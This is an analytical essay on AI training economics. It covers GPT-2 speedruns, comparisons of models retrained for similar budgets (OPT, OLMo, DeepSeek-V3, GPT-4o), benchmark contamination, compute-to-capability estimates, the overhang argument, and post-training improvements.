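A recipe tuned this closely to one small model may not suit another. The djdumpling team tried optimisers that keep long-running averages, but these failed, partly because the run lasts only about 1,500 steps, too few for the averages to settle. Such optimisers might do better in a longer run, so a method that fails in the competition could still help a large developer.

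It can also reward changes that help nobody else. Stopping 30 steps early saved the team 1.6 seconds but left the loss at 3.283, just above the target of 3.28. A small correction to attention brought the loss back under the target, for a net saving of about 0.6 seconds. Another contestant saved about 1.5 seconds by changing the number of certain control parameters from 64 to 56 or 72, though nobody fully understands why this helped. The choice of machine affects the time by more than a typical late record does. The program that officially took 81.8 seconds took 85.9 on eight H100s from a different provider.

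Some of the gains carry over to larger models. Jordan applied the methods of mid-October 2024 to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the size of the full GPT-2. It matched GPT-2 on HellaSwag for $233, while Karpathy's version cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. The same methods had made the small model 3.4 to 3.8 times faster to train, so much of the gain remained in a model twelve times as large. Jordan concedes that some tricks are unlikely to scale, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network. Muon has spread furthest, and METR notes that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, two far larger Chinese models, adopted it.

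Nanochat is better evidence for a general training recipe than the speedrun is, because Karpathy accepts only changes that work across a range of model sizes. The model is still very small by current standards, and he says talking to it is like talking to a kindergartener.

All these remakes are cheaper copies of GPT-2, and none was an attempt to train a better model on the original $43,000 budget. At $3.53 an hour, that budget would rent about 12,000 H100-hours, enough at nanochat's utilisation for about 500 times as many operations as the January run.

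## Larger models trained again for similar money or compute

The remakes of GPT-2 aimed only to match it. Several pairs of larger models come closer to a same-budget retraining, though each departs from it in some way. Meta copied GPT-3's recipe on newer chips and got a similar model for a fraction of the price. New recipes brought much larger gains. DeepSeek-V3, whose final training run cost about as much as GPT-3's, scored twice as high on MMLU's exam questions. Scores like these probably exaggerate the improvement, because newer training data looks more like the tests.

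| Pair | Released | Training FLOP (10²³) | Cost of final run | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 → OPT-175B | 2020 → 2022 | 3.14 → 3.15 | about $12 million → $1.7 million | Roughly equal on 10 of 16 tests |
| OLMo 7B → its revision | February → April 2024 | 1.0 → 0.9 | – | MMLU 28.3% → 54.3% |
| OLMo revision → OLMo 2 7B (larger budget) | April → November 2024 | 0.9 → 1.8 | – | MMLU 54.3% → 63.7% |
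| OLMo 2 32B → Olmo 3.1 32B | March → late 2025 | 13 → 11 | – → at least $2.75 million | MMLU 77.1% → 86.4% |
| GPT-3 → DeepSeek-V3 | 2020 → December 2024 | 3.1 → 33 | at least $4.6 million → $5.6 million | MMLU 43.9% → 87.1% |
| GPT-4 → GPT-4o | March 2023 → May 2024 | undisclosed | about $40 million → – | Epoch AI's capability index 125.8 → 128.8 |

OpenAI never published the cost of training GPT-3, so there are two estimates. One is the $4.6 million minimum. The other, an informal estimate made in late 2022, is $12 million, with a range of $5 million to $33 million.

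### GPT-3's recipe on newer chips

OPT-175B differed from GPT-3 mainly in its chips, A100s instead of V100s, and in its training text, which Meta assembled itself. Zhang and colleagues tested the model on 16 standard tasks, following OpenAI's prompts. Without worked examples in the prompt, OPT roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks and did worse on three. Both models' scores on the other three varied unpredictably, probably because those tests have only 56 to 277 questions each. With worked examples, OPT's average fell a little behind GPT-3's.

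The clearest differences between OPT and GPT-3 probably come from their training data. OPT's included a lot of unmoderated Reddit discussion, which Zhang and colleagues suspect made it both better than GPT-3 at recognising hate speech and more likely to write something toxic. OPT's dataset had only 180 billion tokens, so training on 300 billion meant going through it about 1.7 times.

*LLaMA* (2023), another Meta paper, assumes from OPT's logs that OPT took 34 days to train. That is 0.81 million A100-hours, or 4.4 times fewer GPU-hours than GPT-3 took. The A100's higher peak speed accounts for a factor of 2.5, and better use of the chips for about 1.8. However, failures stretched the run to about two months, and counting all of that time would reduce the saving to a factor of about 2.5.

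Zhang and colleagues also claim one-seventh of GPT-3's carbon footprint, which does not mean one-seventh of the computing. By the figures in *BLOOM*, OPT used 324 megawatt-hours of electricity, a quarter of GPT-3's total, and the remaining factor of 1.8 comes from cleaner electricity. The informal estimate also gives a factor of 7, but in dollars and mainly from cheaper computing. That figure is much less certain than the one for electricity because the range for GPT-3's cost is wide.

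OPT is an imperfect test of hardware because its text and code also changed. Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner test in *OLMo*, training the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same text in the same order, once on AMD chips and once on 216 NVIDIA A100s. After 2 trillion tokens the two versions scored almost the same. A newer chip can improve a model only if the developer spends the saving on a longer or larger run, which Meta didn't do with OPT.

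### OLMo 7B and its revision two months later

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute, publishes the training text, code and logs of its OLMo models, which makes their generations unusually easy to compare. Ai2's *OLMo 1.7–7B* (2024) describes a revision of the 7-billion-parameter model that scored 52% on MMLU, 24 points more than the version released two months earlier. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, later gave both versions the same tests and measured a rise from 28.3% to 54.3%. The revision was trained on 2.05 trillion tokens instead of 2.46 trillion, so it took about a sixth fewer FLOP.

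Ai2 credits better data, a new two-stage training procedure and changes to the architecture. The data changed most:

- Ai2 removed near-duplicates, which cut its main collection of web pages by 48%.
- A classifier filtered out low-quality pages.
- About a tenth of the new mixture came from sources chosen to help with specialised knowledge and reasoning, such as scientific papers, mathematical web pages and Flan, a collection of tasks written as instructions with answers.

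In the second stage, the model trained on 50 billion tokens of selected text while the learning rate fell to zero. The architecture handled texts of up to 4,096 tokens, twice the previous limit.

Ai2 made these changes together, so the two scores don't show how much each one contributed. Groeneveld and colleagues had already improved the first version by training it for 1,000 more steps while lowering the learning rate to zero, which is partial evidence of the learning rate's effect.

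The 26-point rise on MMLU is also less dramatic than it sounds. MMLU questions have four possible answers, so guessing scores 25%, and the first OLMo scored barely above that. Yet it was normal for its size on other tests, averaging 69.3% on eight tests of common sense and basic science, compared with 70.5% for Meta's Llama 2 7B. On HellaSwag, the revision gained only 2 points. Much of the MMLU gain may therefore come from the model learning to handle exam questions. Ai2 had also been concentrating on "a few key evaluation metrics, such as MMLU" since the first release.

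A third model gives stronger evidence that a better recipe can improve results on many kinds of test. The DCLM project, whose filtered dataset appeared earlier, trained its own 7-billion-parameter model with about 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP, the same as the first OLMo. It beat that model on all ten tests run by Walsh and colleagues, including MMLU (64.4%) and TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge (72.1% against 64.1%). The two models came from different teams, but they were almost the same size and only months apart.

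### OLMo 2 and Olmo 3

OLMo 2 7B was trained on 4.05 trillion tokens, using about twice the revision's FLOP. Its average over the ten tests rose from 50.7% to 62.9%, but these figures don't show how much of the gain came from the extra compute. On MMLU it scored slightly below the DCLM model, which was trained with little more than half as many FLOP. Its lead over that model came from other tests, particularly school mathematics and reading comprehension.

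The OLMo 2 models are a more useful comparison for retraining GPT-3 with the same compute. The 7-billion-parameter version used 57% of GPT-3's FLOP and scored 63.7% on MMLU, while the 13-billion-parameter version used 1.5 times GPT-3's FLOP and scored 67.5%. GPT-3 scored 43.9%. A developer with GPT-3's compute and this published recipe could therefore expect a score in the mid-60s. The test set-ups differed, but that can't explain a 20-point gap.

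Ai2's next generation, Olmo 3, allows a comparison between two 2025 models with published compute, OLMo 2 32B and Olmo 3 32B. OLMo 2 32B trained on 6.6 trillion tokens and Olmo 3 32B on about 5.8 trillion, so the newer model took roughly 12% fewer FLOP before fine-tuning. The smaller Olmo 3 doesn't suit a same-budget comparison. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives its training data as 6.08 trillion tokens, 50% more than OLMo 2 7B's.

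Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, compare the finished assistants.

| Test | OLMo 2 32B Instruct | Olmo 3.1 32B Think |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 77.1% | 86.4% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 36.4% | 57.5% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 49.2% | 96.2% |
| AIME 2025 (a harder competition) | 0.9% | 78.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 10.6% | 83.3% |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 85.8% | 93.8% |
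| PopQA (recall of facts) | 37.2% | 30.9% |

These gains are very large for a model trained within a year of its predecessor on slightly less pretraining compute. But OLMo 2 replies directly, while Olmo 3.1 Think first writes out a long chain of reasoning, which uses extra compute for every answer. Comparing the base models would tell us more about what retraining achieved.

The account of Olmo 3's costs is also unusually complete. Training the 32-billion-parameter thinking model took 56 days on 1,024 H100s, including crashes, which Ettinger and colleagues price at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per GPU-hour. At the late November 2026 price of $2.95 per H100-hour, it would cost $4.1 million, still less than the lowest figure for GPT-3. These figures exclude the research behind the training recipe and the further reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that turned Olmo 3 into the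 3.1 version in the table.

### DeepSeek-V3 on roughly GPT-3's budget

The closest case to retraining GPT-3 on the same budget is DeepSeek-V3, which a different company, DeepSeek, released in December 2024. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That works out to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 10.5 times GPT-3's total.

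The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.788 million GPU-hours of training on the H800, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $5.576 million. GPT-3 took 3.55 million GPU-hours on far slower chips, and its minimum price of $4.6 million works out to $1.30 per GPU-hour.

| | GPT-3 | DeepSeek-V3 | Gain |
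|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $4.6 million | $5.6 million | 1.2× |
| Peak 16-bit TFLOP/s per dollar of hourly rent | 96 | 495 | 5.1× |
| Utilisation, from whole-run totals | 20% | 33% | 1.7× |
| Training FLOP | 3.1 × 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 10.5× |

DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in FP8, and the 33% would be about 17% if measured against the chip's FP8 peak. The budgets match only loosely. Adjusting for inflation between 2020 and 2024 would bring them closer, but if GPT-3 cost $12 million, DeepSeek spent less than half as much.

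DeepSeek-V3's base model, before any fine-tuning, scored 87.1% on MMLU, 43 points above GPT-3. The OLMo 2 results suggest that about half of that gain could have come from a better training recipe with no extra operations. The other half came from using ten times as many operations and from further improvements to the recipe, including its data. This split is rough because points are harder to gain near the top of the scale than in the middle.

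DeepSeek's figures are consistent with each other, though *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that some people have doubted them. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicts 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours from the model's published design, close to what DeepSeek reported. A utilisation of 33% is also ordinary for 2024. Neither calculation would reveal a false token count or unreported runs, because both start from DeepSeek's own numbers.

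More seriously, DeepSeek's price leaves out all earlier research and experiments, as well as salaries and the collection of text. Buying a cluster like DeepSeek's, with 2,048 GPUs, would cost about $89 million at the $43,400 per H100 worked out earlier. GPT-3's $4.6 million also covers only the final run, so the two prices are still comparable. At the H100 rental price of late November 2026, DeepSeek's run would cost $8.2 million.

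OpenAI has since used a similar amount of compute to train an open model, gpt-oss-120b, released in 2025. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 2.1 million H100-hours for the model, which would cost $4.2 million at $2 an hour. As with the smaller gpt-oss-20b, some of its gain over GPT-3 may come from OpenAI's stronger models.

DeepSeek-V3 can also serve as a cheaper counterpart to a much more expensive model from the same year, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million H100-hours to train, 11 times as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek tested both base models in the same way, and its own did better on most tests, scoring 64.4% against 52.8% on MMLU-Pro and 61.6% against 49.0% on MATH. Llama was a dense model, which put it at a large disadvantage from the start.

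### GPT-4 and GPT-4o

GPT-4 and GPT-4o would be the most natural test, since OpenAI trained both. GPT-4o came out 14 months after GPT-4 and scores only 3 points higher on Epoch AI's capability index. But OpenAI disclosed neither model's training compute, so the small gain could reflect a much smaller budget, little improvement in the training recipe or a decision to make the model cheaper to run.

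The result also depends on the measure used. In the Arena-Hard test, an AI judge compares two models' answers to difficult requests. GPT-4o scored 80.4% in the version DeepSeek ran, where GPT-4 Turbo compared its answers with the original GPT-4's. Users might well notice that difference, even though the index barely changed. Better fine-tuning can make answers clearer and more complete without adding to the model's knowledge, and AI judges may give higher scores to longer or better formatted answers.

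DeepSeek-V3 scored 85.5% on the same test and 88.5% on MMLU, slightly above GPT-4o's 87.2%. Its final training run cost about a seventh of Cottier and colleagues' estimate for GPT-4. The two amounts were calculated differently, but training a model of GPT-4's class had clearly become much cheaper within two years.

### Large gains in mathematics, few in factual recall

In four pairs of models, the newer model was trained with the same compute as the older one, less, or only slightly more, and the gains were very uneven across different kinds of test.

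| Pair | MMLU | Mathematics | Recall of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B → its revision | 28.3% → 54.3% | GSM8K 9.2% → 27.7% | TriviaQA 64.1% → 58.8% |
| Llama 2 13B → OLMo 2 7B | 55.7% → 63.7% | GSM8K 28.1% → 67.5% | TriviaQA 81.3% → 78.0% |
| OLMo 2 32B → Olmo 3.1 32B | 77.1% → 86.4% | MATH 49.2% → 96.2% | PopQA 37.2% → 30.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B → DeepSeek-V3 | 84.4% → 87.1% | MATH 49.0% → 61.6% | TriviaQA 82.7% → 82.9% |

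Recall of facts fell in three of the pairs and stayed level in the fourth. Model size may explain one of the falls, since OLMo 2 7B has only about half as many parameters as Llama 2 13B, but it can't explain the other two, where the models are the same size. In the first pair, the stricter filtering may have removed pages that contained the answers. DeepSeek-V3 also scored lower than GPT-4o on SimpleQA, another test of facts, with 24.9% against 38.2%. DeepSeek attributes this to using more of its training tokens for Chinese knowledge, and the model did well on the Chinese version of the test.

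Prediction of ordinary text also improved less than exam scores. On the Pile, DeepSeek-V3 needed 0.548 bits to encode each byte and Llama 3.1 405B needed 0.542, where lower is better. DeepSeek-V3 was slightly worse on this measure, although its 12-point lead on MMLU-Pro would suggest a clearly better model. It still nearly matched Llama with an eleventh of the GPU-hours.

One reason for the difference is that developers now choose training data with the tests in mind. OLMo 2's base model did badly at school mathematics after its main pretraining, so the team added a stage with synthetic mathematics problems and the official training questions of GSM8K, the test they wanted to improve on. They also used 200 of the 1,319 test questions to decide which data worked best, and reported the final score on the remaining 1,119. Walsh and colleagues disclose all of this, and other developers do similar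 things. SmolLM3, a small open model, was trained on synthetic questions based on GSM8K's training set and on instructions based on IFEval's rules.

Training on practice questions is legitimate and may really make a model better at mathematics, but it's less clear how far the skill extends. Walsh and colleagues kept four tests aside while they developed OLMo 2, apart from those 200 questions. Compared with the April revision, the new 7-billion-parameter model rose from 22.1% to 31.0% on one of them, MMLU-Pro, and from 43.9% to 50.4% on AGIEval, a set of real admission and professional exams. The gains therefore carried over to tests the team had not used, though both are still exams and OLMo 2 had twice the compute. Its score on TriviaQA also rose, from 58.8% to 78.0%, so newer recipes don't have to sacrifice factual knowledge.

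### Fine-tuning and stronger teachers

Fine-tuning alone can produce some of the largest gains, without retraining. Ettinger and colleagues report results for Qwen 2.5 32B, a Chinese model, and for a version that DeepSeek fine-tuned on answers from its reasoning model R1. Fine-tuning raised the score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 15.7% to 70.3%, but raised MMLU by only 3.4 points. Olmo 3.1's large lead over OLMo 2 in mathematics could therefore come mostly from fine-tuning. Its 9-point gain on MMLU is harder to explain that way and suggests a better base model.

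This kind of fine-tuning takes little text. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reports that the step-by-step reasoning examples for the smaller Olmo 3 total 45.4 billion tokens, less than 1% of the tokens used in its pretraining. But the examples usually come from a stronger model. DeepSeek-V3's fine-tuning took only 5,000 GPU-hours, or $10,000, because R1 had already been trained to reason, and V3's price does not include that training.

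DeepSeek measured the effect of training an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, on examples from R1. V2.5's score on 500 MATH problems rose from 74.6% to 83.2%, and its average answer grew from 769 to 1,510 tokens. Users pay for about twice as much text per answer, so part of the cost of the improvement falls on running the model rather than training it. This does not affect the comparison with GPT-3 above, which uses DeepSeek-V3's base model.

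A developer without a stronger model to copy has to pay for its own reinforcement learning. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists about 258,000 H800-hours, or $530,000, for that stage of MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model. That is about 50 times as much as DeepSeek-V3's fine-tuning took.

### Leaked questions, erratic scores and missing failures

Contamination means that test questions have leaked into the training text. The risk is greater for newer models because their web data dates from after the tests came out, and old questions have had years to spread. Developers can check for it, as Zhang and colleagues did when OPT scored surprisingly well on a set of conversations called ConvAI2. They searched the training text for the first conversation in the set and found nothing. They then ran the model on a test set that had never been public, and it did just as well. Outsiders can search the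 training text of the OLMo models themselves, but not that of DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek has not released.

Test questions leaked into training data can also make a training method look effective when it isn't. Ettinger and colleagues cite studies in which reinforcement learning raised scores as much with meaningless rewards as with correct ones, and they list test questions in the earlier training data as a possible cause.

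A score can be badly wrong even when it is reported honestly. In Walsh and colleagues' table, Qwen 3 32B gets 34.0% on GSM8K, while the smaller 14-billion-parameter version gets 87.3%. The larger model is surely not that much worse at school mathematics, so its answers were probably misread during scoring. DeepSeek found a smaller discrepancy between two versions of a large model, one of which was also trained to predict a second token ahead. They predicted the Pile almost equally well (0.658 and 0.657 bits per byte), but one scored 9 points higher on a programming test and 1 point lower on MMLU. Any single test can therefore be misleading by several points, and averages over many tests are safer.

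Comparing training loss would avoid some of these problems, but loss depends on the text being predicted. OLMo 2 had a higher training loss than its predecessor, even though it was the better model. A fair comparison would measure both models' loss on the same text, which neither had seen in training.

The pairs in the first table are mostly successes, and failed repeats attract less attention. EleutherAI, an open research group, also set out to replicate GPT-3, but by late 2022 it had only reached 20 billion parameters. Apertus, a Swiss open model from 2025 with 70 billion parameters, trained on about 15 trillion tokens and took about 6 million H200-hours, more than twice as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek-V3. In Ettinger and colleagues' tests it scored 70.2% on MMLU, 7 points below OLMo 2 32B, which used about a fifth of the FLOP. Apertus had other aims, including support for a very large number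 of languages, so a low score on English exams doesn't make it a failure. Still, a newer recipe and a larger budget don't guarantee a higher score, and a team planning a repeat may not do as well as DeepSeek.

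## How much capability the extra compute would add

At late-2026 GPU rental prices, GPT-3's training budget would buy about eight times as much compute as it originally did. On a logarithmic scale, that is half the increase in compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and with modern training methods the new model would probably be better than GPT-4. GPT-4's budget would not go nearly as far, and at recent rental prices it might not even cover the original number of operations.

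### GPT-3's budget in late 2026

Besides the minimum of $4.6 million and the informal estimate of $12 million for GPT-3, a figure of $5 million circulated in 2020. Andy Jones explains its origin in his essay from that year, *Are we in an AI overhang?* The figure assumes V100s bought for $10,000 each, written off over one year and running at 30 TFLOP/s. For GPT-3's FLOP, these assumptions give only $3.3 million. The later count of 3.55 million GPU-hours gives $4.1 million at the same price and write-off period. So $5 million is a fair round number, though near the bottom of the range.

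Suppose an H100 rents for $2.88 an hour, between the $2.74 of mid-October and the $2.95 of late November. At 40% utilisation, about what Meta achieved with Llama 3, the budget buys:

> ($5 million ÷ $2.88) × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is 7.9 times GPT-3's total. Cheaper peak performance contributes a factor of 3.9 and higher utilisation a factor of 2.0. The result depends heavily on the inputs.

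| Assumption changed | Compute relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|
| None | 7.9× |
| GPT-3 cost $12 million | 19× |
| H100 at $1.70 an hour (one-year contract, October 2025) | 13× |
| H100 at $4.50 an hour (Nebius list price, October 2026) | 5.0× |
| Utilisation stays at 20% | 3.9× |

GPT-4 was probably trained with about 68 times as much compute as GPT-3. An eightfold increase is about half that step, because two in a row multiply compute by 64.

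### From compute to loss and index points

Ho and colleagues relate a model's capability to the logarithm of its training compute, and their results can be converted to Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 on their scale and 130 on the index, while GPT-5 scores 2.65 and 150, so one unit on their scale equals about 24 index points. With their average slope of 0.168, ten times the compute adds about 9 index points. Using the slopes for separate Llama families instead gives 7 to 11 points.

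The next table combines the eightfold increase with low and high compute multipliers for GPT-3's recipe. The losses come from the corrected version of DeepMind's formula.

| Recipe | Multiplier | Effective compute relative to GPT-3 | Loss | Index gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 as trained | 1 | 1× | 2.009 | – |
| Same recipe, larger run | 1 | 8× | 1.949 | 8 |
| Better split between size and data | 1.6 | 13× | 1.939 | 10 |
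| Better split, architecture and data | 18 | 140× | 1.896 | 20 |
| The same, with a tenfold gain from data | 59 | 460× | 1.881 | 25 |

The losses in the last two rows are what GPT-3's own recipe would reach with that much compute. A developer might not measure these values, because better training text improves test scores without necessarily lowering the loss on the old text. Overlap between the improvements would also make the gains in both rows smaller. Tripling the multiplier adds only 5 points, so the disagreement over data has a limited effect on the estimate.

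DeepSeek-V3, which was trained with 10.5 times GPT-3's FLOP, provides a check on the table. Epoch AI gives it 133 on the index and gives the original GPT-4 126. GPT-3 has no score because Epoch AI leaves out models from before 2023, but if GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through extra compute alone, GPT-3 would score about 109, or about 24 points below DeepSeek-V3. Extra compute accounts for 9 of those points, and the rest implies a compute multiplier of about 37. GPT-4 surely had a better recipe than GPT-3, which would make GPT-3's score lower and the multiplier higher. But DeepSeek-V3 learned from R1, a stronger reasoning model, so part of the 37 depends on having such a teacher.

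OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scores 141. Its training took 2.1 million H100-hours, which would cost $6.0 million at $2.88 an hour. A developer with little more than GPT-3's budget and stronger models to learn from can therefore expect to pass GPT-4 comfortably.

### GPT-4's budget

Chip performance per dollar of purchase price has improved by a factor of 3.7 since GPT-4. In Epoch AI's series, the A100 scores 0.63 per dollar in early 2023 and the GB300 scores 2.33 at the end of 2025. The GB300's score reflects its FP4 speed. A developer gets only about 2.2 times as many operations per dollar when training in 16 bits, and about 4.4 times as many after moving to FP8.

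Renting gives a much worse result. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's hardware and energy cost about $40 million. The table shows what that sum buys on H100s at 40% utilisation.

| Price per H100-hour | Compute relative to GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| $1.30 (owner's cost) | 2.1× |
| $1.70 (one-year contract, October 2025) | 1.6× |
| $2.40 (one-year contract, April 2026) | 1.1× |
| $2.95 (late November 2026) | 0.9× |

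Rising GPU rents erased the entire gain in about a year, and switching to newer chips doesn't restore it. At $10.85 an hour, B300s would provide only 0.6 times GPT-4's compute in 16-bit arithmetic. In FP8 they would provide 1.1 times if the run kept 40% utilisation, but DeepSeek-V3's training run reached only about 17% of its chips' FP8 peak.

The $40 million is an owner's cost, so comparing it with a rental price is a little unfair, but comparing two rental prices also shows little gain. A one-year H100 contract cost $2.65 to $3.30 an hour in the second half of 2023, so someone who rented H100s then would get about the same amount of compute for the money now. The gain also depends on the original budget. If GPT-4 cost $100 million, the highest reported figure, the same budget would buy 2.3 times its compute at the late-November rental price.

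Even the 3.7-fold gain in compute would improve the model only modestly, by about 5 index points, while a 2.2-fold gain would add 3. Assuming OpenAI divided GPT-4's compute well between model size and training data, the formula gives a 0.9% fall in loss for the 3.7-fold gain, from 1.900 to 1.883.

Ho and colleagues also link capability to METR's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long people take) that a model can complete at a given success rate:

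> time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

For GPT-4, this relation gives a task length of just under 4 minutes, and a 3.7-fold increase in compute raises that to about 8.5 minutes. The relation fits the models in METR's data fairly well (R² = 0.85), but it describes software tasks, and longer tasks also depend on skills that more pretraining may not improve.

Better training methods would add far more capability than better chips. Ho and colleagues estimate that, at constant training compute, capability rises by about 0.3 units a year, or 7 index points, with a range of 2 to 12 points. DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b, trained with about a sixth of GPT-4's compute, score 7 and 14 points higher than GPT-4, respectively. A developer who could afford only 0.9 times GPT-4's original operations would still get a much better model.

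### Why some tests jump and others barely move

A 1% or 3% fall in loss can mean a large gain on some tests, because loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are easy or irrelevant to any one test. Suppose the average falls by 0.06, as in the larger run with GPT-3's recipe, and all of the improvement comes from 2% of the tokens. The loss on those tokens then drops by 3, which makes the correct token about 20 times as likely. Real improvements are spread over more tokens than this, but not necessarily evenly.

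A small improvement in accuracy per step can greatly increase the share of long problems a model solves. If a solution takes 20 steps, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time solves 36% of the problems, while one that gets each step right 98% of the time solves 67%.

The index rests on a formula that describes the result for whole tests:

> score = σ(α × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and α is large when a test's questions are all about equally hard. The curve is steepest where a model gets half the questions right. An improvement that raises a model's score from 50% to 88% on one test would raise it from 2% to 13% on a much harder test and from 98% to 99.7% on a very easy one.

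Epoch AI's data for three mathematics tests show this. GSM8K contains school problems, OTIS Mock AIME is modelled on a difficult competition, and FrontierMath has problems up to research level.

| Model | Index | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 98 | 17% | – | – |
| Llama 2 70B | 117 | 70% | – | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126 | 92% | 1% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130 | – | 7% | 1% |
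| GPT-4.1 | 136 | – | 38% | 6% |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 150 | – | 87% | 25% |

Retraining GPT-4 with 3.7 times the compute would take it to about 131. Its GSM8K score would hardly change because it had already solved nearly all the problems. On OTIS Mock AIME, models near that level score about 7 to 14%, so its score might rise tenfold but would still be low. Its FrontierMath score would stay close to zero.

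This makes it easy to exaggerate or dismiss the gains from retraining by choosing the test. Epoch AI found dramatic gains both from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on the tests that were prominent at each time. The index is less selective, but it compresses many skills into one number. A model from a developer that concentrates on programming may do better on programming tests, and worse on image tests, than its index score predicts.

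### The overhang argument

Jones's essay describes a more dramatic possibility, an overhang, in which people have had the means to build a much more powerful system for some time without realising it. When somebody does build one, it is far more capable than anyone expected. Jones feared in 2020 that GPT-3 had exposed such an overhang and would prompt projects 100 times larger within months.

Jones argued that large technology companies could afford a billion-dollar model as soon as their executives took the idea seriously. GPT-3 had cost perhaps $5 million in computing and $10 million in labour, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital investment. Jones found few other limits that seemed firm. Enough text existed, for instance, and GPT-3's chips amounted to only about 1% of NVIDIA's quarterly datacentre sales, though several projects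 of 100 times the size could exhaust the supply. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, another essay prompted by GPT-3, adds that the model's huge increase in size had not led to the diminishing returns many people expected.

Jones was roughly right about the scale but wrong about the timing. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, almost three years after GPT-3, and used an estimated 68 times as much compute. Nine months after the essay, Jones conceded that events had fallen well short of these fears, and that persuading the people who controlled the budgets was much harder than expected.

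Only the essay's cost estimates concern what the same budget could buy. Jones put GPT-3's computing at about $1,000 per petaflop-day (10¹⁵ FLOP/s sustained for a day) and calculated that gaming cards could in principle cut this to $25. Jones suspected that other bottlenecks would prevent this, and they evidently did. In the GPT-3 calculation above, a petaflop-day of useful training costs about $175 in late 2026, seven times the $25 lower bound from 2020.

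A same-budget version of the overhang argument would be that better chips and methods accumulate while a developer leaves an old model alone, so a second run gets all the gains at once. GPT-3's 140-fold increase in effective compute fits this argument. Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* also supports it, since newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 do better on two difficult tests than older models trained with the same compute.

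Part of the gain comes from correcting mistakes that can be corrected only once. For GPT-3, higher utilisation and the better split between model size and data together contribute a factor of about 3.2. Without them, the 140-fold increase falls to about 44-fold and the index gain falls from 20 points to 15, so these corrections account for only a quarter of GPT-3's gain. The developer of a recent model has probably made them already, which would leave less to gain from retraining it. A third run could not repeat them either, so it should not be expected to bring a similar jump.

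The estimate of 9 points per tenfold increase in compute already includes diminishing returns, since each extra index point takes about 28% more compute than the last. Returns may diminish faster than that. Among the Llama 3.1 models, Epoch AI's scores rise by 10 points from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters but by only 3.5 from 70 billion to 405 billion. Because Meta trained all three on about the same amount of text, the first step gained about 11 points per tenfold increase in compute and the second fewer than 5. This is a reason to treat 9 points as optimistic for very large runs, but it doesn't prove that progress stops, because the uncertainty intervals for the two larger models overlap.

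The strongest objection to the idea of a sudden jump is that successor models have already used the gains. Developers have put the improvements into new models every few months since GPT-4. If better chips were the only change, a retrained GPT-4 would reach roughly the level of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024. By June 2026, the best model on the index had reached 162, 36 points above GPT-4. A retrained GPT-4 would be much better than the original but would surprise nobody who had followed the field.

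An overhang could still exist where developers have not yet applied a new method to their largest models, as with training methods for reasoning in 2025.

### Improving the model after training

A developer can also keep the old model and improve it with further training or better use, often at a small fraction of the cost of retraining. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared such techniques by their compute-equivalent gain. A technique with a gain of 5 raises the model's score as much as using five times the training compute would have.

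| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (learning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools) | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | over 9 on many tests | none | 10× |
| A trained checker that picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200× |
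| Learning from a larger model's explanations | about 10 | 2.5% | unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | about 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | 10% | unchanged |
| InstructGPT (learning from human examples and preferences) | over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests | 0.31% | unchanged |

Most of the techniques give a larger gain than the hardware improvement available to GPT-4, but these gains are not equivalent to those from a larger training run. Extra pretraining helps with almost everything, whereas access to a calculator helps mainly with arithmetic. The gain can vary widely between kinds of task, as InstructGPT's entry shows. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, have low confidence in each estimate, and don't know how much the techniques would add in combination.

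Their method usually compares a small improved model with a larger unimproved one, so the larger model's flaws affect the result. Toolformer is credited with a gain of more than 20-fold because it beat GPT-3, which took 20 times as much compute to train. But GPT-3 wasted over a third of that compute through a poor split between model size and training data. The evidence supports a gain of more than about 13-fold when the comparison is with a model without this flaw.

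Instruction tuning and step-by-step reasoning have become standard since the study, so a developer can add them to GPT-3 but not to a recent assistant that already has them.

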